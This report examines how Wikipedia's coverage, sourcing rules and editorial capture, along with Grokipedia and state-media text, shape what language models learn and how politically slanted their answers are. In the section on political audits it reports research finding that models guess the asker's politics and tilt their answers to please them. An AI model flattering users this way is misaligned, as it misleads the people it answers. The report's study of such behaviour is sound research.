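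Editors of each language edition decide for themselves which sources are reliable. Persian Wikipedia relies on Iranian state media, and in 2022 other editions were citing sites that English Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted. Where a government controls much of the press, editors who follow the due-weight rule may give the official account the most space. Critics whom that press ignores may also fail the notability test.

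Croatian Wikipedia shows what can happen when a small group controls how editors apply the rules. From 2011 to 2020, far-right nationalists dominated it and falsified articles on subjects such as fascism, Croatia's Serbs and the Ustaše, the country's wartime fascist movement. In 2013 it had only 466 active editors, 27 of them administrators. That year Croatia's education minister advised students not to use it. The group's members were not banned until 2021. In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation also banned several administrators and users of Serbian Wikipedia who supported the country's governing party.

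### What does a missing article do to a model?

The lack of a Wikipedia article affects what a model learns if it leaves the model with too little text about the subject. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) provides the classic evidence that the amount of text matters. For each trivia question, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

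BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. People who could read the relevant text scored highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

The researchers tested whether the documents caused the difference in accuracy by training a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had few, because the first model had already gotten most of those wrong. Losing one Wikipedia article would therefore probably matter little for a famous subject, and a model might not have learned about an obscure subject from a single article anyway.

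### What have larger models changed?

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on rare facts. Newer models have done much better than that forecast suggests, but rare subjects are still harder for them than common ones.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula:

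score = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = 1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19

Here *P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for the amount of training text. The formula gives these scores:

| Model size | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.81 |

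The larger model does better on the rare topic than the smaller one does on the common topic, so size can make up for much missing text. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores. The study did not alter any model's training data, so it shows only a correlation.

The largest model that Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works. Across all 24 topics, however, its scores barely correlated with the number of works. The disadvantage may be limited to very rare topics for a model of that size, though each topic's score is based on only ten references.

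A model may also leave out more facts about obscure subjects without making more mistakes. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided subjects into three groups by popularity, measured by the number of statements about each in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of reference facts it produced, was 24% for the least popular group and 39% for the most popular. Its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, was similar for the two groups, at 76% and 79%, so a reader who only checked the model's statements would not notice the difference in recall.

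A model may not learn what a Wikipedia article says, especially if the article is in a smaller edition. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked about each fact eight times each in Arabic and English, and counted it as unknown in a language if fewer than a quarter of the answers were correct. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among facts about the most popular tenth of subjects, every model lacked at least 58%.

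A 31-billion-parameter model recalled 12.9% of the facts in Arabic, compared with 6.5% for a 12-billion-parameter model in the same family. The largest model in the study had 120 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models probably recall more.

Models can also learn one account of a subject and omit another. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, wrote 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. They found the disagreements in web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of questions and only one for 45.3%. Models tended to give both accounts more often when more documents supported the less common one.

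This is only an indirect warning about minority viewpoints. Most of the questions concern facts such as dates, and Pan and colleagues kept only accounts they could confirm in authoritative sources such as Wikipedia. The test therefore left out accounts that appear in no such source.

### How accurate are models on subjects Wikipedia lacks?

For LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski had models write an encyclopedia from memory. Each model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects that article linked to, and so on. GPT-5-mini produced about a million articles. In a random sample of 1,000, only 567 were on subjects that had Wikipedia articles.

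Another model split each article into claims and checked them against Wikipedia or a list of 133 other sites, including government pages and academic publishers. It labeled each claim confirmed, refuted or unverifiable.

| Subjects | Evidence | Confirmed | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Not in Wikipedia | Other sites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |
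| Whole random sample | Other sites | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |

GPT-5-mini did about as well on subjects without a Wikipedia article as on subjects with one when the researchers checked both against the other sites. The confirmed share for the whole sample was then 56.5%, which implies about 56% for the subjects that Wikipedia covers. In the first two rows, accuracy is about 11 percentage points lower for the subjects Wikipedia lacks, but those rows aren't directly comparable because they use different evidence.

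This is reassuring only for subjects the model brought up itself, because a person it had learned nothing about would not appear in the sample. The researchers also found no usable evidence for 28% of the subjects missing from Wikipedia, and the model's claims about those may be less accurate.

### When can other sources fill the gap?

LLMpedia shows that models learn about many subjects without a Wikipedia article, as expected when most training text comes from the wider web. Lois K. Alexander Lane, who founded a museum of Black fashion, had no Wikipedia article until eight years after her death, but *The Washington Post* published her obituary in 2007. A Senate challenger usually has a campaign website and local news coverage. A model can learn about both from these sources, or a chatbot can look them up.

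However, the web often has few documents about the subjects that Wikipedia covers thinly. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by how many relevant documents each corpus contained. Wikipedia's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with the rankings from two web corpora, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Adding web text would therefore mostly add documents about subjects that Wikipedia already covers well.

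Retrieval helped the models in that study most on rare facts, but they searched Wikipedia, so they could not have found a subject it lacked. A search of the whole web or a library of digitized books can find such subjects if someone has published the information and put it online.

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that most knowledge appears only rarely in web-scale training text. Some knowledge never reaches the web. A missing Wikipedia article is therefore likely to be hardest to replace when its subject is documented mainly offline or in languages with little text online. If a local leader's life is recorded only in paper archives or oral history, for example, neither web text nor retrieval can fill the gap.

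## What changed when Grokipedia dropped Wikipedia's sourcing rules?

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia whose articles come from Grok, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It launched on October 27, 2025, with 885,279 articles. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had called Wikipedia woke and supported accusations that it leans left, and xAI presented Grokipedia as the truthful alternative. Readers can't edit articles but can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects.

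Studying Wikipedia alone makes it hard to separate the effects of its editors from those of the press they rely on. Grokipedia provides a comparison because it covers many of the same subjects, often in the same words, without Wikipedia's editors or sourcing rules.

### Why the comparison is useful but not clean

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia within three days of its launch. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia. The researchers split each article into short passages and compared the passages' embeddings with those of the matching Wikipedia article. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for those without it. Some articles without the notice also contained copied text, including one on an Indian power station that reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error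 "Commissioned on 1996."

Because the two encyclopedias share so much text, differences between paired articles are unlikely to come from their subjects. But more than the sourcing changed. A language model replaced the volunteers, xAI wrote the model's instructions, and Musk has publicly attacked some of the people the articles describe. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) point out in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* that the prompts are not public. So an outsider cannot tell whether a given change came from looser sourcing, Grok's own tendencies or an instruction.

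Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that Grokipedia was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and pages where Wikipedia's editors had recently undone one another's changes. The largest differences therefore tend to appear in well-sourced and disputed articles. The study treated a missing notice as a sign of rewriting.

### What does Grokipedia cite?

Triedman and Mantzarlis checked both encyclopedias' citations against Wikipedia's perennial sources list, on which Grokipedia itself is now deprecated.

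| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Triedman and Mantzarlis, who had no access to xAI's instructions, conclude from the citations that xAI had largely lifted Wikipedia's "sourcing guardrails."

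The last row of the table exaggerates the difference. Grokipedia's articles are longer and have about twice as many citations, so each has more chances to include a bad source. The shares of citations don't have this problem.

Judging sources by Wikipedia's list is also somewhat circular, because an encyclopedia that ignores a rule will break it more often. The researchers repeated the test with reliability scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Neither the list nor the scores cover most of the citations. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the Wikimedia organization, but he did the study independently and published the data.

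The problem was worse for disputed subjects. Of 2,056 Grokipedia articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors class as controversial, 85.5% cited at least one "generally unreliable" source. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, quotes Mantzarlis's figure of 53% for Wikipedia.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links in Grokipedia that cited conversations with Grok as sources. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cited a chat in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer included a caveat that part of it was speculative. Wikipedia's rules on self-published material and living people would exclude such a source.

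Indicator, a publication that Mantzarlis writes for, found that only 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, were to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. That was about twice Wikipedia's share. Even if all the extra citations had favored one political side, they would have raised that side's share across the site by only about three percentage points. They could matter much more in particular articles, but they couldn't by themselves explain a large overall shift.

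### Did the news sources move to the right?

The largest peer-reviewed comparison is Mohammadi and Yasseri's *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (2026). They started with Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles and found 17,790 of them on Grokipedia in November 2025. They then combined eight measures of similarity in vocabulary, meaning and style. The pairs fell into two groups, with 34% very similar and 66% clearly different.

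The researchers then gave each article the average political score of the news outlets it cited, based on the outlets' social media audiences, much like the scores Yang and Colavizza used. Among the very similar pairs, the scores barely differed. Among the other pairs, Grokipedia's sources were further right on average, although many individual articles moved left. The rightward shift was strongest in religion, history, and literature and art. Politics was not among the subjects with the largest shift in sources, although it was among those where the texts differed most.

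In the rewritten articles, the news outlets that Grokipedia cited most were still predominantly left-leaning. This is weak evidence that Wikipedia's lean comes partly from the supply of news reports, and not only from its editors' preferences. If editors' preferences were the only cause, a hostile rival without those editors might have cited a more balanced set of outlets. The evidence is weak because Grok may have started from Wikipedia's articles and inherited some of their sources.

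### Praise and controversy in opening sections

An article's tone can change while its sources stay the same. Hadad and colleagues examined tone in the text before an article's first heading, which is often all that people read. They chose 170 widely read pages on US politics, 145 on geopolitics and 59 related to conspiracy theories. A language model labeled whether each sentence praised its subject and whether it focused on conflict or controversy. For each label, a page's score was the share of its sentences that received it.

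The researchers then ranked each encyclopedia's pages by praise and by controversy, and compared the rankings. For praise, the rank correlation was 0.65 in geopolitics, 0.54 for conspiracy-related pages and 0.47 in US politics. For controversy, it was 0.65, 0.47 and 0.41, respectively. Pages with more praise or controversy on Wikipedia thus tended to have more of it on Grokipedia, though the match was weakest in US politics.

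Grokipedia's article openings had more praise and less controversy than Wikipedia's for several figures on the American right, including Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that Grokipedia gave controversies more prominence in its articles on two politicians on the left, Keir Starmer and Pramila Jayapal. These are selected examples, so they can't show how Grokipedia treats politicians in general.

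### Four models rate articles on politicians

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested this more systematically. They matched 1,394 politicians who had served in national governments between 2016 and 2023 with experts' ratings of their parties on nine ideological dimensions. Four language models then rated each politician's Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favor). The articles date from March 2026, when Grokipedia's were less than half as long as at launch.

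All four models, including Grok, rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than Grokipedia's.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

To find out which politicians each encyclopedia favored, the researchers fitted this formula:

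*W* − *G* = −0.165 + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₉*x*₉ + error

*W* and *G* are one judge's ratings of a politician's Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles. Each *x* is the party's position on one dimension, in standard deviations from the sample's average. For economic policy, where a positive *x* means right-wing, *b* was −0.226. If a party is one standard deviation to the right and average on everything else, the formula gives −0.165 − 0.226 = −0.391, so Grokipedia's article is about 0.4 points more favorable. For a party equally far to the left, the result is 0.061, so Wikipedia's article is slightly more favorable.

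Separate estimates for each encyclopedia help test xAI's claim of correcting a bias. Wikipedia's ratings had no statistically significant link with economic position, while Grokipedia's rose by 0.221 per standard deviation to the right. Grok seems to have added an economic slant where the judges had found none. Wikipedia had a small lean on gay and transgender rights, with ratings rising by 0.077 per standard deviation toward the liberal position. Grokipedia had a slightly larger lean in the opposite direction, with ratings falling by 0.095.

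### Could the judges be biased?

Vlahos and colleagues chose judges from companies in three countries because models differ in their political leanings. They took the parties' positions from human experts so that the judges' own leanings would not define the categories. Subtracting one rating from the other removes any generosity or harshness that a judge applies equally to both articles on a politician.

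The judges' definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's policy, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same and only about 4% switched between favorable and unfavorable.

The researchers go too far when they argue that Grok's verdict on Grokipedia shows the slant is in the articles and not in the judges. Suppose all four judges detect praise of conservatives more readily than praise of liberals. If Grokipedia's articles praised everyone a little more, the judges would report a right-wing slant that wasn't there, and subtraction would not remove it. Most leading models lean left in published tests, though the evidence on Grok is mixed. The study has no human ratings to settle the question, and its formulas don't adjust for article length.

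### What is the case for Grokipedia?

Musk claimed that Grokipedia would "exceed Wikipedia by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy," according to *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. None of the four studies supports a claim that large, but they contain some points in Grokipedia's favor.

Nineteen of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sources are academic sites, compared with two of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's own rules rank peer-reviewed work above newspapers, so this is arguably an improvement. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found some rewritten articles easier to read. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits AI with finding details in obscure parts of the web, which could help with subjects whose coverage is thin and scattered. Readers who think Wikipedia relies too heavily on left-leaning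 newspapers could reasonably welcome the shift in sources.

None of the four studies checked whether the articles were true. PolitiFact found much copied text, and weaker sourcing where the two encyclopedias differed.

Corrections have been unreliable as well. *Grokipedia ne répond plus* (Guyot, 2026) reported that Grokipedia had changed no articles after April 24, 2026. Writers for Lawfare, a publication on law and security, tested the system that summer by suggesting that the article on SpaceX mention the company's stock market launch in June. Other users had already suggested this, and it was still awaiting review. On Wikipedia, any volunteer could have added the sentence with a citation. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok had started processing suggestions again by the end of September.

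### How often do chatbots cite each encyclopedia?

The most widely repeated figures come from an early 2026 report in The Verge. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reproduces part of it and identifies the source as Glen Allsopp of Ahrefs, which sells web search data. Ahrefs collected ChatGPT's responses to 13.6 million prompts. Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 of them, or about 1.9%, while English Wikipedia had around 2.9 million citations, according to Storyboard18, which is about 11 times as many.

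Storyboard18 also reports a much lower estimate from the marketing firm Profound, which put Grokipedia at 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Profound counted citations and Ahrefs counted responses, but this can't explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT would have needed roughly 100 to 200 citations per response for both figures to be true of the same answers. The two firms probably used very different prompts.

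In March 2026, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reported a broader count by Ahrefs that covered Google's AI search features, Perplexity and Copilot as well as ChatGPT. Ahrefs found 24.9 million citations to Wikipedia and 356,200 to Grokipedia, a ratio of about 70 to 1. Relative to Wikipedia, Grokipedia still did far better with chatbots than with people, since Wikipedia had an estimated 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines.

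These ratios may be out of date, because a site's position can change quickly. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell by 86% within weeks in August 2026, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). English Wikipedia still ranked first in Ong's *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (2026), with 10.1% of the citations that went to the top 50 sites in a sample of US queries.

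### Citations are not evidence of training

A chatbot that retrieves a Grokipedia article can give the user a claim from a source that Wikipedia's editors reject. This doesn't show that the model learned anything from Grokipedia in training, and a training corpus collected before October 27, 2025, cannot contain Grokipedia's articles.

Evidence that a model was trained on Grokipedia would have to come from its training corpus, such as a count of Grokipedia's pages in a published dataset. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes that xAI does not disclose its training data, so this is unknown even for Grok. Mohammadi and Yasseri warn that future models may learn from AI-written encyclopedias, but they did not test whether any model has.

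If developers collect Grokipedia's pages and filter out near-identical documents, they would tend to remove the articles copied from Wikipedia. The rewritten articles, where the studies found the largest political differences, would be more likely to remain.

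## Do slants in training text show up in models' answers?

A slant in Wikipedia matters to a model's users only if it carries over into the model's answers. Most tests find that language models lean left on political questions, and most studies of Wikipedia find that it leans left too. The match could be a coincidence, or Wikipedia and the models could both reflect the same newspapers and scholarship, so researchers have tried to trace particular slants from training text to answers.

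### How do models answer political questions?

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. The longest had 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with those of real respondents. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of the questions. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the share was 75% to 82%.

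The researchers then repeated 500 of the more partisan questions and changed only what the prompt revealed about the person asking.

| Who was asking | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A single sentence about the asker moved every model to the Republican side. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher, the results stayed within five percentage points of the first row. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models guess who is asking and adjust their answers to please that person, a tendency known as sycophancy. When they asked models what an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

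Models whose answers already match Democrats' on three-quarters of the questions have little room to move further left, so their small shift for a progressive asker is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it may seem. Training text could also explain why the models predict that a stranger wants a left-leaning answer. The results still show that an audit measures how a model responds to a particular kind of asker, who may differ from the model's users.

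The way a model is tested also affects the slant it shows. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, to eight open models in 14 languages. They also varied the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options, among other things. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their scores depended considerably on the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format.

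Debevc and colleagues also found that a model that picks answers at random scores near the center under their procedure. So a small model with a centrist score may not be responding to the content of the questions. The same problem affects tests of base models, which often fail to follow instructions.

Some audits that appear to measure political slant also count other faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The chatbots' answers on elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. An accurate and balanced answer that relied on a poor source would count as a failure, so the 90% figure is a poor measure of slant.

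### Which way do the training corpora lean?

Researchers can compare a model's answers with its training text only if the corpus is public. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) covers three families of models whose corpora do not overlap. The first version used OLMo 2, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and a revised version replaced OLMo 2 with Olmo 3.

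For the revised version, the researchers examined between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models labeled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them settled disagreements. The neutral label included both centrist documents and those with no political content.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
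|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3 post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Olmo 3 post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the imbalance was largest in the post-training data. The first version of the study reported higher ratios, from 2.3 to 12. Olmo's newer datasets may account for some of the drop, but the researchers also changed the classifier, so the direction of the imbalance is more reliable than the exact ratios.

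Ceron and colleagues checked their classifiers against news articles that people had labeled. The first version's classifier labeled 75% of 4,434 articles correctly. In a smaller sample, the revised version's classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which suggests that the table understates the imbalance.

Errors on neutral documents could have the opposite effect. The revised classifier labeled 14% of neutral news articles as left- or right-leaning. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, since it gave one of those labels to only about 6% of Dolma 3. But neutral documents are so common that even rare errors matter. If the classifier mislabeled 1% of them as left-leaning, about 9 of the 38 left-leaning labels in every 1,000 Dolma 3 documents would be mistakes, and the true ratio of left- to right-leaning documents would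 be 1.3 instead of 1.8.

A simpler check, which needs no classifier, supports the general direction of the result. In the first version of their paper, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from news outlets with known leanings and adjusted for the number of outlets on each side. Left-leaning outlets made up 59% of the adjusted total in OLMo 2's pretraining data, 65% in its mid-training data and 62% in RefinedWeb, or left-to-right ratios of about 1.5 to 1.9.

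Wikipedia was among the sources of left-leaning documents in OLMo 2's mid-training mix. This is unsurprising because Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up about 7% of that mix, and a large source can supply many left-leaning documents even if only a small share of its pages lean left. The share of Wikipedia's own pages that lean each way would be a better measure of its slant.

### Do the models agree with their corpora?

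Ceron and colleagues next measured stances on eight policy issues, such as immigration, the environment and the welfare state. For a corpus, they used this formula:

corpus stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

*S* is the number of documents that support a policy, and *O* is the number that oppose it. Of the OLMo 2 pretraining documents checked for stances, 32% supported a larger welfare state and 4% opposed it, so (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*) = (32 − 4) / (32 + 4) = 0.78. For tougher law-and-order policies, 11% supported them and 16% opposed them, which gives −0.19.

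For the models, they used 239 statements from online questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries compare parties. They wrote each statement in six ways, combined it with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. They then calculated:

model stance = (1 / *n*) Σ *a*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

Here *n* is the number of statements about the policy that the model answered, and *r*ⱼ is its average response to statement *j*, from −1 if it always disagreed to 1 if it always agreed. The value of *a*ⱼ is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing the policy.

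Suppose a model agrees with free childcare 90% of the time and disagrees 10% of the time, so *r* = 0.8. It agrees with cutting unemployment benefits 30% of the time, so *r* = −0.4. Agreeing with the second statement means opposing a larger welfare state, so we reverse the sign of its *r*. The model's stance on a larger welfare state is then (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6.

Across the eight issues, the models' stances closely followed those of their training documents. The average correlation was 0.87 in the first version and 0.88 in the revised one. The match was already strong before post-training, with a correlation of 0.92 between Olmo 3's base model and its pretraining corpus. Pythia was the exception, with many invalid answers and a correlation of 0.66 that was not statistically significant.

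### Why doesn't the correlation show cause?

Ceron and colleagues say that their results do not establish causation. Each correlation is also imprecise because it rests on only eight points, one for each issue. For Falcon 2, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.98.

A larger problem is that the corpora contain nearly the same stances. In the first version, the stances in Falcon 2's corpus had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's answers and 0.99 with the stances in OLMo 2's corpus. Falcon 2's answers must therefore also have a correlation of at least about 0.7 with the stances in OLMo 2's corpus, which Falcon 2's developers did not use, so a high correlation can't show that a model learned its positions from its own corpus.

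Something else could also have produced both sets of stances. Environmental protection, for example, has more supporters than opponents in most published writing. A model might favor it because of its pretraining text, because the people who wrote or rated answers for post-training favored it, or both.

The study provides even less evidence about Wikipedia's effect, because it did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without Wikipedia's text. It lists no separate Wikipedia dataset for Falcon 2, yet that model's training text and answers leaned in much the same direction as Olmo's. This suggests that a model can acquire such a lean without a separate Wikipedia dataset, although the web pages in Falcon 2's training data may include copies of Wikipedia articles.

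### Tracing state media through training

The closest causal evidence concerns state control of the media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses China as its main case because the government's influence on the press there can be traced. China's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, and the researchers had identified 530,694 articles that followed them. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that promotes Xi Jinping's ideas.

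They first looked for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public web corpus. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with the state's articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording reached the corpus through other websites.

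OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorized phrases typical of Chinese state media. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. A model is unlikely to produce ten specific words in the right order unless they appeared in its training data.

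To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen little Chinese. They trained separate versions on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates;
- random web pages that matched neither group.

The researchers then put every version through the same English-language post-training and asked it about China's leaders and institutions. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets also made the answers more favorable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles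 denied it and called China a democratic country.

This experiment supports a causal conclusion because the researchers chose which text each version received. The effect was strongest in Chinese and in languages that share some of its characters, such as Japanese, but it also appeared in English.

The researchers used that pattern to look for the same influence in commercial models, whose training they could not alter. They asked questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had people judge which answer was more favorable to China's government. For GPT-3.5, the judges picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On questions that were not about China, they picked it about half the time. The differences were even larger for GPT-4o and Claude Opus when a language model judged their answers, and the pattern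 also appeared with questions from real users.

Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the speakers of a language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the country's own language than in English.

The language comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who write in Chinese may think better of China's government for other reasons. The experiment used a small model, and its training may differ from how companies train theirs. Still, the studies together are persuasive evidence that text from an organized source can spread across the web, enter a training corpus and change a model's answers to users.

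### Which parts apply to an encyclopedia?

Like the Chinese state, Wikipedia produces a great deal of free text in a consistent style, and other websites copy it. Developers can also train on Wikipedia late in training, much as Waight and colleagues did with the scripted articles. The researchers also looked briefly at official vaccine schedules and found signs that institutions other than state media can influence models.

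They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a critical mass of text on a subject, phrases key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. English Wikipedia meets neither part of the last condition. Its articles on American politics compete with a huge supply of English-language news, commentary and scholarship, which its editors cannot censor.

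Wikipedia's neutrality policy also makes the second condition harder to meet, because it discourages editors from repeating one side's position as scripted news does. Any slant is likely to be in emphasis and word choice, which may be harder for a model to learn than a slogan. The large effect of scripted news is therefore a poor guide to the size of Wikipedia's effect in English.

A smaller edition could come closer to meeting the conditions. One group controlled Croatian Wikipedia for years, and Croatian has far less text online. An experiment like the one with Llama 2 could test whether Croatian Wikipedia's falsified articles would have changed a model's answers in Croatian.

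### Could the slant come from post-training instead?

The conclusion of *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) seems to contradict this work. Bladon and Bent compared seven base models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones, with their post-trained versions. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The researchers wrote short accounts of conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. They used different pairs of countries, reversed the order and the roles, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, since a model that really favors one country should then name the other. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually changed their answer this way.

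Bladon and Bent measured preference in log-odds:

preference = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

A score of 0 means the model is equally likely to choose either country, while 1 means it favors China by about 2.7 to 1. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which did not differ significantly from 0, even though its pretraining text was mainly Chinese. The post-trained version scored 2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favor.

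In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction you would expect from its maker's nationality. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved toward it, though only Qwen ended up clearly favoring it. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight.

The paper's title overstates the findings. Six of the seven base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15, and −0.73 means odds of about two to one against China. Bladon and Bent treat the seventh separately because its developer may have included instruction data in pretraining. They also acknowledge that base models may have preferences the test did not bring out.

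Qwen is their best case because its base version put 99.8% of its probability on the two permitted answers. That shows it had learned the test's format, but a model can choose a letter without using the story. Debevc and colleagues found the same ambiguity in centrist scores.

Reward models score answers during post-training so that developers can reinforce the better ones. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues found that reward models trained to prefer truthful statements tended to lean left. A developer aiming only for accuracy might therefore also strengthen a political lean.

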